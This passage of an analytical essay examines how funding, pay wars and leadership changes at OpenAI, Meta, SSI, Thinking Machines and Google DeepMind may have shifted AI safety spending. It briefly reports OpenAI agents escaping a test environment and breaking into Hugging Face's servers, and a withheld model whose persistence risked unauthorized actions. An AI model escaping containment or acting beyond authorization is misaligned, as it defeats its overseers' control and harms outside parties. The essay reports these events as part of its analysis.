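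A fall in staff also does not show that managers cut a budget. Most of these researchers chose to leave, and OpenAI might have been willing to replace them. They may have left because the company gave them too little compute, because they no longer trusted Altman, or because rivals made them good offers. Kokotajlo said that his concerns about the company's culture had begun before November 2023 and that the failed dismissal "sealed the deal".

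Departing employees' statements are hard to interpret, because OpenAI required them to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change it. In a warm farewell message, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). In his deposition, he said he had left because he had a "big new vision" that suited a new company better. At the trial, he said the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important long-term work, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

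### The AGI Readiness team and the money raised in October 2024

The AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Campbell, a member, testified that the team studied the risks of AGI and was especially concerned about a few companies controlling most of the technology. Fortune (2024) reported that when Brundage resigned as the team's leader in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI was breaking it up and moving its staff to other teams. Campbell left after looking for a place to continue the work and not finding one. In early 2026 OpenAI also closed Mission Alignment, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor.

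Three weeks before Brundage's announcement, OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if the company did not change its nonprofit-controlled structure within two years. At the trial, Altman argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

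The funding and the closure were close enough in time to suggest a connection, but its nature isn't obvious. The stronger argument is that new investors expected a return, so management had less patience for work that might delay products or embarrass the company. On the other hand, more money should have made it easier to keep a small team that used little compute. Campbell testified that OpenAI had already been moving from research toward commercial products during her years there, so the change began before this round of funding.

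### Beliefs, scarce compute or lost influence

The beliefs explanation is that OpenAI cut safety work because the people in charge worried less about catastrophe than those who had left. Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and that people like Altman, who were interested in profits, did not. Sutskever had told three directors that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's summary of an extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

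But Altman ran OpenAI when it made the pledge, when managers refused the team's requests and when the team closed. He had signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and nothing suggests that he became much less worried between that summer and the following spring. As with Zuckerberg at Meta, an unchanged belief can't by itself explain the change.

Altman and Sutskever may have differed more about which safety work was useful than about how likely a catastrophe was. When Leike left, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes. Kahn took their reply to favor testing the models under development over theoretical work on controlling future ones. If OpenAI had moved people and compute from theoretical work to testing, its total safety allocation might not have fallen. But according to Fortune's sources, staff had only nine days to test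 the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. That is some evidence against such a shift, since testing was the kind of work management said it preferred.

Scarce compute explains the early refusals best. OpenAI didn't have enough chips for its paying customers in November 2023, and it resumed new subscriptions only in mid-December. The refusals were also probably not just a matter of Altman's friends against his opponents, because Murati took part in them. She had signed the extinction statement, and Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo against Altman came from her. But managers with too few chips still have to rank the requests, and leaders who worried more about AI risk might have put the Superalignment team higher.

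The team's loss of influence is the best explanation for why things got worse for it after November. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. By most accounts, the team's access deteriorated at the time he stopped working there. This need not have been a punishment, since any team that loses its most powerful advocate is likely to do worse in the next budget.

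Influence and beliefs are hard to separate here, because a leader's beliefs affect the budget only as far as that leader has power over it. One way to express this is as a weighted average:

worry behind the budget = sum over leaders of (share of influence × level of worry)

Suppose a chief executive has half the influence and a worry level of 4 out of 10, a chief scientist has a fifth of the influence and a level of 9, and everyone else has the remaining 30 percent and a level of 5. The average, weighted by influence, is 5.3. If the chief scientist loses all influence, and the chief executive and the others each gain 10 percentage points, the average falls to 4.4 and the lab behaves as if its leaders worry less, even though nobody has changed their mind.

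By this measure, the dismissal probably did reduce the worry about safety among the leaders who set OpenAI's budget. But Sutskever was also a co-founder, one of the most respected researchers in the field and the head of the team that needed the compute, so OpenAI lost more than his worry. A team working on faster chips or better chatbots might have lost just as much if he had led it and voted against Altman. Testing this would require a comparison with a team at OpenAI that had nothing to do with safety and lost its advocate in the same week.

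The AGI Readiness team is the closest thing to a contrasting case. Its leader, Brundage, worked on AGI risk but was one of the first to call for Altman's return, so he was not on the losing side in November 2023. OpenAI still closed the team eleven months later. A purge of the board's allies can't easily explain the closure, and neither can a shortage of chips, since the team needed few. Management's view of the work's value is a likelier explanation, although Brundage had decided to leave, and companies often break up small teams when their founders go.

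## 2025: the bidding war for researchers and new leaders at Meta and Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever and Murati, both central to OpenAI's crisis, went on to found their own labs. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, and Murati started Thinking Machines Lab early in 2025. That summer Meta set out to hire researchers from both, as well as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. The commercial shock this time was a jump in pay for skilled researchers. It could shrink safety's share of a lab's payroll even if no manager changed the safety team, and rivals could also hire away the lab's leaders.

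### Reported pay and confirmed pay

Almost all the best-known pay figures come from reporters' sources, and Meta disputed several of them. Bloomberg put the pay package of Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's work on AI models, at $200 million over several years, according to Fortune (2025). The New York Times put that of Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, at $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

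The largest figure is also the most doubtful. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down a package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion and then joined Meta a few months later. Meta called the number "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to Particle.news' *Meta Lands AI Prodigy for $250M as Top Researcher Rejects $1.5B Offer*. Tulloch decided to leave Meta in September 2026, less than a year after he arrived, according to Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. People who leave early usually receive only part of a multi-year package, so even an accurately reported offer can overstate what the company spent.

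Meta's managers confirmed much less. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told employees that the company had "a small number of leadership roles" to fill and that the people who fill them "command a premium", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Many of the other offers were between $1 million and $1.4 million, according to a Verge article that Techyes reposted. Fortune put the ordinary pay range for Meta's research scientists at $305,000 to $581,000 a year, with a median of about $400,000.

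If the report about Deitke is right, his package averages $62.5 million a year, as much as 156 research scientists earn at median pay. A few such hires can distort a lab's payroll figures even if everyone else's pay stays the same. OpenAI also began to raise pay after losing staff to Meta, which made the bidding war a common shock, though labs with less cash or more sought-after researchers were more exposed to it.

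### Meta puts a newcomer in charge of AI

Meta was under competitive pressure but was not short of money. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed developers in April 2025, and *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) described the new lab as "a bold bid for relevance" against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reported that Meta's finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

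In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On June 30 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's AI work would move under a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as Meta's first chief AI officer, Fortune (2025) reported. The new organization included FAIR, Meta's long-term research group. LeCun kept the separate title of chief AI scientist, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs, Names Who He Poached*.

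Wang reorganized the lab again in August, and by then he oversaw thousands of people, according to Fortune (2025). In October he cut about 600 jobs, roughly a sixth of the lab's jobs. The cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure, but not the small group of new recruits building Meta's next model. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

Competition led to Wang's appointment and could have changed Meta's safety allocation under any leader, so it is a confounder. The bidding war was an outside shock for OpenAI and SSI, but at Meta, Wang and Zuckerberg recruited together and drove up pay, so part of Meta's higher payroll was a consequence of the leadership change. An analyst who subtracted the effect of higher pay equally at every lab would remove some of Wang's effect from the estimate for Meta.

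### What Zuckerberg, LeCun and Wang had said about catastrophe

Zuckerberg had dismissed doomsday scenarios in 2017. In July 2025 he wrote in a public letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. The letter was less dismissive, but he published it while trying to recruit researchers, some of whom worried about those risks. A year later Platformer criticized another of his manifestos for treating AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the harder problem is whether people can control the systems at all.

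LeCun was much blunter. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

Wang had taken the danger seriously in print before he joined Meta. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive. They warned that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons and that developers could lose control of a superintelligent system. In November 2026 Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraints, and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). The later post is poor evidence of what he thought in 2025, because he wrote it 17 months into the job and described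 an AI system's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, as a turning point.

The leadership change therefore gave day-to-day control of Meta's AI to someone more worried about catastrophe than LeCun, and probably more than Zuckerberg. Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind had a similar result in 2023. At Meta, though, LeCun may have had little say over budgets even before the change, and Zuckerberg kept final authority.

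It is also unclear how Wang's kind of worry should affect a budget. He had campaigned for the United States to beat China in AI, and *Superintelligence Strategy* is largely about rivalry between states. Someone who fears that a hostile government will build superintelligence first might put more chips into capabilities. The coefficient *b*, which measures how much safety allocation changes as leaders become more worried, could be close to zero or negative for this kind of worry.

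### Meta's safety staff and safety framework

Nobody outside Meta knows how many people worked on catastrophic risk there before or after Wang arrived. In 2023 the company had broken up its Responsible AI team, which had not worked on catastrophic risk. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Meta named two groups, one for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, and one for AI security, but gave no number. OpenAI and Anthropic also described their teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a figure, saying it had more than 10.

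Meta's published safety framework allows a better comparison because versions exist from before and after the leadership change. The first, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out in April 2026 and adds loss of control, which it defines as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful system, with no feasible way to regain it. It also makes the chief AI officer responsible for giving the director of alignment and risk enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". Few lab documents specify who must fund safety work. This one does, but it sets no minimum, so Wang could comply at many different levels of spending.

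The 2026 framework is weaker on one point. The 2025 framework called for Meta to halt development of a model that reached critical risk, while the 2026 framework allows development to continue if the company judges that catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

Neither change can be credited to Wang without comparing Meta with other labs. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and competition is the obvious common cause. Google DeepMind also extended its framework to cover misalignment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. Meta would therefore have had a legal reason to cover loss of control regardless of who ran its AI work.

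The Future of Life Institute's grades lead to a similar conclusion. Meta scored 1.06 out of 4.3 in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July 2025, and 1.32 a year later. Over the same year, the score rose by 0.25 at Google DeepMind, 0.18 at OpenAI and 0.02 at Anthropic, an average of 0.15. Meta's rise of 0.26 was 0.11 larger than the average for these three labs, but almost the same as that of Google DeepMind, which Hassabis ran throughout. Including Elon Musk's xAI, whose score fell by 0.58, increases Meta's advantage to 0.29. The estimate nearly triples when one lab is added, so it can't support much of a conclusion about Wang, especially since the institute added two indicators between its last two editions.

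Meta did a good deal of visible safety testing under him. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is more than 100 pages long and is signed by the two safety groups. They could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would reach Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks, but they judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with safeguards in place. On a test of harmful behavior by AI agents, where lower is better, the model's score fell from 47.7 in version 1.0 to 1.1 in version 1.1. These results do not show how many people or chips the safety work took.

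Much of this testing also had a commercial purpose. According to The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go*, Meta was preparing an agent called Hatch to act on users' behalf and had to make it safe before release. An agent with access to people's money and messages won't sell if it goes wrong. FAIR, whose research was mostly long-term and had little to do with safety, lost staff in the October cuts. Competition alone would produce roughly this combination of more product testing and less long-term research. Growth in safety research that no product needed would be a clearer sign of Wang's beliefs, but Meta has published too little about its staffing to show whether that happened.

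### A lab where everything counts as safety

Meta's recruiting also led to a change of chief executive at SSI. Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors* summarized press reports that Meta tried to buy the company, failed, and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. In a message published by SSI (2025), Sutskever told staff and investors that Gross's time there had been "winding down" and that his last day was June 29. Sutskever became chief executive, and Daniel Levy, the third founder, became president.

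When Sutskever became chief executive of SSI, control over the budget may hardly have changed. He wrote that the technical team "continues to report to me", so he probably set research priorities both before and after. The case is otherwise unusually well suited to isolating the effect of a leader's beliefs. SSI had raised $1 billion the year before and had no product whose sales could collapse, and Sutskever was one of the best-known people in the field to have argued for spending heavily on safety.

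Even a complete change of control at SSI would not produce a measurable change in its safety allocation. Fortune reported at the company's launch that its founders described safe superintelligence as its "sole focus". If all of SSI's work counts as safety, its safety allocation is 100 percent under any leader. Suppose SSI used half its chips to study how to control advanced systems and half to make them more capable, and a new leader changed the split to 10 and 90. The official share would still be 100 percent. Under the strict rule that Dean and Larsen proposed, which counts anything that advances capabilities as capabilities work, the share would fall from 50 to 10 percent, but only someone who could see what each project did could measure the fall.

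SSI has kept its projects secret, but a change in its release plans could be one sign of a change in priorities. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that Sutskever had said SSI might not release a product until it had made a fundamental advance in safety, but that by January 2026 some listeners took his remarks on a podcast as a hint that it would release something sooner. This possible shift came some months after Gross left and during a period of intense competition.

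The episode does show a leader's values affecting a commercial decision, since Sutskever turned down wealthy buyers and said the company would see its work through. A commercial shock like this bidding war can also leave a lab with more committed leaders, because people open to a large offer tend to leave and those who care most about the original mission tend to stay. Whether that happened at SSI depends on why Gross left, which he and Sutskever have not explained in detail.

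### Thinking Machines loses its founders

Thinking Machines lost leaders to job offers from rivals, whereas in ordinary companies a commercial shock usually removes a leader through the board. Murati raised about $2 billion for the company in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion. Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. At least two other researchers left in the same week.

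The companies' accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed him over his conduct, according to a press report that Kahn and Goldman cite. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote on social media that the hires had been in the works for several weeks. In a memo to her staff, she wrote that Zoph had told Murati he was considering leaving before Murati dismissed him, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Studies of chief executives depend on sorting departures into dismissals and resignations, but here even the people involved disagree about which it was.

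One former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Larger labs could offer more cash, and shares that employees could sell sooner. Kahn and Goldman also considered two other possible reasons, a shortage of chips and frustration over the company's product plans.

The same researcher suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising. The company was then in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and investors dislike seeing founders leave. High pay elsewhere can therefore draw leaders away, which makes it harder to raise money and leaves less for every team that brings in no revenue. The high pay is a confounder and the fundraising trouble is a mediator, but an outsider would see both as commercial pressure in the same few weeks.

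People can also move again before anyone has measured the effect of their first move. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz joined Meta in August 2026. Meta was his third lab in eight months.

### How higher pay changes safety's share

Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, and each costs $1 million a year. Safety accounts for 10 percent of pay. If rivals bid up the pay of capability researchers to $2 million, the lab spends $100 million on safety staff and $1.8 billion on the others, and safety's share falls to 5.3 percent. Nobody has changed jobs, and the lab does exactly as much safety work as before. In general:

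safety's share of pay = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

Here, *s* is safety's share of research staff, and *r* is the average pay of a capability researcher divided by that of a safety researcher. In the example, *s* stays at 10 percent while *r* rises from 1 to 2.

If the lab then doubles the pay of its safety researchers to keep them, the share returns to 10 percent, and its safety budget doubles to $200 million, again with no extra work done. Economists deal with this problem by valuing quantities at the prices of a fixed year. A lab could do the same by valuing each job at its 2024 pay, before the bidding began.

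Headcount is steadier, but higher pay can still raise or lower safety's share of staff. If 20 of the 100 safety researchers take better-paid capability jobs at the same lab, that share falls to 8 percent. If the lab instead can't raise its payroll above $1 billion and keeps its 100 safety researchers at $1 million each, it can afford only 450 capability researchers at $2 million each. Safety's share then rises to 18 percent, even though the lab's leaders are no more worried than before.

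Compute should respond least to higher pay, since a researcher who earns twice as much doesn't automatically use more chips. To compare this with a change in beliefs, suppose safety uses 6 percent of research compute, and new leaders who worry less about risk move 20 safety researchers and a third of the safety team's chips to capability work.

| Safety's share of | Before | Capability pay doubles, same beliefs | Less worried leaders, same pay |
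|---|---|---|---|
| research staff | 10 percent | 10 percent | 8 percent |
| research pay | 10 percent | 5.3 percent | 8 percent |
| research compute | 6 percent | 6 percent | 4 percent |

If only safety's share of pay falls, the cause is probably the bidding war. If all three shares fall, the cause is probably a decision by managers. Managers could still be responding to competition, so the pattern narrows down the causes but doesn't prove that beliefs changed. Recruiting can also lower safety's share of compute, which makes the two causes harder to tell apart. Kahn and Goldman thought access to chips might be a significant reason for the defections from Thinking Machines. If a lab adds chips to attract recruits, safety's share of compute falls even though the safety team keeps all of its own chips.

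Counteroffers might reveal more about leaders' beliefs than any of these shares. When a rival offers a safety researcher and a capability researcher the same terms, market pay is the same for both, and the lab has to decide how much it values keeping each one. If a lab regularly matched offers to capability researchers but let safety researchers leave, that would show how its managers ranked the work. But safety researchers may be easier to replace or less useful to the product, so the comparison would work best within one lab, before and after its leaders changed.

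## 2026: OpenAI reorganizes its safety teams while preparing to sell shares to the public

Sam Altman remained chief executive of OpenAI throughout 2026, but the people in charge of safety below him changed several times. The company was also under commercial pressure because Google and Anthropic had caught up with its models and it was preparing to list its shares on the stock market.

| Date | Event |
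|---|---|
| December 2025 | Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT |
| February 2026 | Reports appeared that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team |
| Late March 2026 | Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams |
| Early April 2026 | Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, went on medical leave |
| Early July 2026 | Simo stepped down. OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, Johannes Heidecke announced that he was leaving as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head |
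| By July 10, 2026 | OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 9, 2026 | OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers |

### Which teams lost resources to ChatGPT

The February 2026 reports that OpenAI was depriving other research of resources to improve ChatGPT come from Criddle (2026), *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a Financial Times article that Ars Technica reprinted. The article relied on 10 current and former employees. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and several people said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the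 video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Both accounts could be true if most of that research concerned language models.

Dataconomy's report drew on the same article, so it is not independent confirmation. It also attributed the shift to Altman's code red memo, which the original article did not. Criddle mentions projects that OpenAI had wound down over the previous year, so part of the shift probably happened before December.

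Most of the research covered in the article had nothing to do with safety. Its closest example is Andrea Vallone, who led work on how ChatGPT should treat users who become attached to it and who left for Anthropic in January. Still, the article provides a rough comparison group. If the video and image teams were losing compute, a safety team that lost compute in the same months might have lost it whatever the company's leaders believed about AI risk.

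The Mission Alignment team is a poor indicator of safety spending because it was small and its work differed from the Superalignment team's technical research. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it existed to promote the company's mission and had seven members, whom OpenAI moved to other teams. They made up less than 0.2 percent of the company's workforce, which Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, in *OpenAI*, put at roughly 4,500 in March.

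### The same chief executive, different safety leaders

A reorganization under the same chief executive changes how much authority the safety leaders have but leaves the beliefs at the top roughly constant, whereas replacing the chief executive may change those beliefs. In the weighted average used earlier for OpenAI's leaders, a reorganization changes the shares of influence while each person's level of worry stays the same.

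Such a reorganization may have only a small effect. Suppose the head of safety has 10 percent of the influence over the budget and a worry level of 8 out of 10, and half of that influence passes to a research executive with a worry level of 5. The leaders' average worry level, weighted by influence, falls by 0.15 points. It fell by 0.9 points in the earlier example, where a chief scientist lost all influence.

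The July merger may not have lowered the average level of worry among leaders. Zeff reported in WIRED that Glaese was already head of alignment and a vice president of research. If she is as worried as Heidecke was, the merger gave a worried leader more authority. There is no good public evidence of how their views compare.

Altman also told staff in late March that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on supply chains, data centers and raising capital, according to The Information. The need for capital is therefore a possible confounder, because it took the chief executive's attention away from safety and could also have reduced the compute available for it. His views may have changed later. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed a voluntary safety pause that would include rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises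 it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). That was two months after OpenAI merged the teams, so it can't explain the merger.

### The arguments for and against the merger

Chen wrote to staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the Superalignment team from the rest of research might have been a mistake all along.

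The Next Web reported that critics argue a safety team inside the research division is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Jain reports to Glaese, and Glaese reports to Chen, whose division builds the models that Jain's staff may want to stop.

But safety leaders had little formal power even before the merger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The merger and staff departures could each change how forcefully someone argues for a delay before the leadership decides. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the advisory group in 2025 according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, left in July, as did Joshua Achiam, the former leader of Mission Alignment.

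Chen's and the critics' views both imply fewer last-minute release delays, either because safety researchers find faults early, as Chen's view predicts, or because nobody is in a position to stop a release, as the critics' does. Their predictions about compute differ. If Chen is right, safety researchers should get more of it, because their work becomes part of every training run. The critics' view implies that safety work should lose compute whenever a training run needs it. Testing which side is right would take data on safety's share of compute, when staff found each fault, and how often models misbehaved after release.

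A second reorganization followed within weeks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides hardly disagree about who does the work. Nobody appears to have lost a job. But two reorganizations in one month make it hard to attribute any later change in safety work to either one.

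### A training pause and a shelved model

In July OpenAI also revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. These steps are not what one would expect from the critics' argument, but the merger probably did not cause them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might pose a "critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its existing policy committed it to pausing development at that point. Anthropic, which had not gone through OpenAI's merger, also paused training (Fortune, 2026).

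OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) provides the closest thing to a figure for safety resources after the merger. It estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models. Monitoring's share of all compute is smaller and depends on how much of its compute OpenAI monitors, which it did not disclose. If the monitored work takes 10 of every 100 units, monitoring adds 2 units, or about 2 percent of the new total. If it takes 50, monitoring adds 10 units, or about 9 percent.

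A pause can raise safety's share of compute without any extra safety work, just as a large training run lowers it. Something like this may have happened in August, because OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to its new, more secure systems.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September is a more direct test of whether the merged safety team could stop a release. Jain said the model fell just short of the company's standard. It pursued tasks more persistently than before, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The decision is weak evidence against the critics' view that the merger weakened the team. Suppose an independent safety team would stop a flawed model 75 percent of the time, and a weakened team 50 percent of the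 time. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the merger had weakened the team would lower that estimate to 40 percent after seeing one model stopped.

OpenAI had also held back models under earlier management structures. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing, according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*. In June 2026, before the merger, the US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).

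OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons for a delay in September. A model that does things its users haven't authorized is a worse product. OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and another popular model would have added to the strain. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced pressure over how people could abuse their models. Even if stricter safety rules caused the delay, those rules may not have resulted from the merger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards that run from training to release, such as isolated test environments and monitoring. These safeguards could reflect the Hugging Face incident, the merger or a change in the leaders' views.

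A delayed release doesn't measure how much a lab allocates to safety, because a team of 10 or 200 people could find a fault that stops a launch, or find none. After the delay, managers might assign more people to fixing the model, or abandon it and move everyone to its successor.

### Three fired researchers

Eleven days after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

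The three disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

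If OpenAI fired them for being open with outside evaluators, the firings support the critics' view that safety staff had lost independence. If they mishandled confidential material, the firings reveal little about the company's attitude to safety. OpenAI did not give enough detail to show which explanation is right. A company preparing to sell shares also has more reason to enforce its rules on confidential information, so OpenAI might have acted more strictly in October 2026 than a year earlier even if its leaders' beliefs about risk had not changed.

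The loss of three people is very weak evidence of a change in how much OpenAI allocates to safety, especially if it replaced them. The more serious harm may be to open disagreement about safety, which would not show up in a budget. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged such disagreement. If a team's members stop objecting, the team can do less good even with the same staff and compute.

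### How a stock market listing affects safety work

Most commercial shocks come from outside a company, but a company largely chooses when to list its shares, and it starts preparing long before the public knows. When a company files confidentially, the US securities regulator reviews a draft before investors can read it. Outsiders therefore can't tell when the listing began to influence OpenAI's decisions, and a comparison of safety work before and after the filing would probably date that influence too late.

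The planned share sale most obviously increases pressure for revenue. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and the chief revenue officer both left in August. A source told Axios that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was building a team he hoped would overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). A company trying to show investors rising sales and controlled costs has a reason to cut safety work that no customer will pay for. Constantin reported that OpenAI had described the changes to its Preparedness team as streamlining before the listing.

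Legal liability creates the opposite incentive. Under US law, investors can sue over important false statements or omissions in the document that offers the shares. A company that promotes its safety work there has to be able to support its claims, though it could also respond by promising less. Disclosure also makes comparisons easier, as Anthropic's filing did for its compute spending. Once shares trade publicly, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could reduce a company's market value by billions of dollars in a day.

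The most likely result is a change in the kind of safety work OpenAI does. Monitoring, product testing and documentation protect a company from accidents and lawsuits that shareholders would notice within a few years. Research on controlling systems that don't exist yet offers shareholders much less. If 40 people moved from that research to monitoring, the safety headcount would stay the same, but the work that depends most on leaders' beliefs would shrink.

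Some growth in OpenAI's compliance work would have happened without a listing, because California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models set requirements that don't depend on whether a company sells shares to the public. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how its practices fit both.

### Fidji Simo's medical leave

Two senior OpenAI executives stepped back for health reasons in April 2026. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, gave up her role to focus on recovering from cancer. Simo, who had more say over the company's priorities, took several weeks of leave after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). The chronic condition makes the heart race when a person stands up. Simo told staff the timing was "maddening", according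 to techyes' *Openais agi boss is taking a leave of absence*. She stepped down in July but stayed on as an adviser.

The April leave is close to the kind of departure a study would need, because no board or investor chose the date. Still, the demands of the job may have affected when Simo had to stop, since she wrote that she had put off medical tests and new treatments so as not to miss a day of work. The July resignation is a weaker natural experiment because OpenAI had had three months to decide how to replace her, and it gave Brockman responsibility for sales strategy as well as products when she resigned.

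Simo's leave would not show how leaders' beliefs affect safety spending, even if its timing were random. She ran products and business operations, and had earlier run Instacart and the Facebook app. Brockman, a co-founder who took over the products, differed from her in many ways besides any difference in their views on catastrophic risk. Altman had also given up direct oversight of safety shortly before her leave began, so a change in the safety budget that spring could have come from either event.

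Her absence might have shown whether safety teams get more compute when the executive who argues for products is away. To find out, a researcher would need each OpenAI team's compute figures for the weeks before and after early April.

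## August 2026: Demis Hassabis hands over the running of Google DeepMind

OpenAI kept the same chief executive through 2026, but on August 5 Demis Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with developers.

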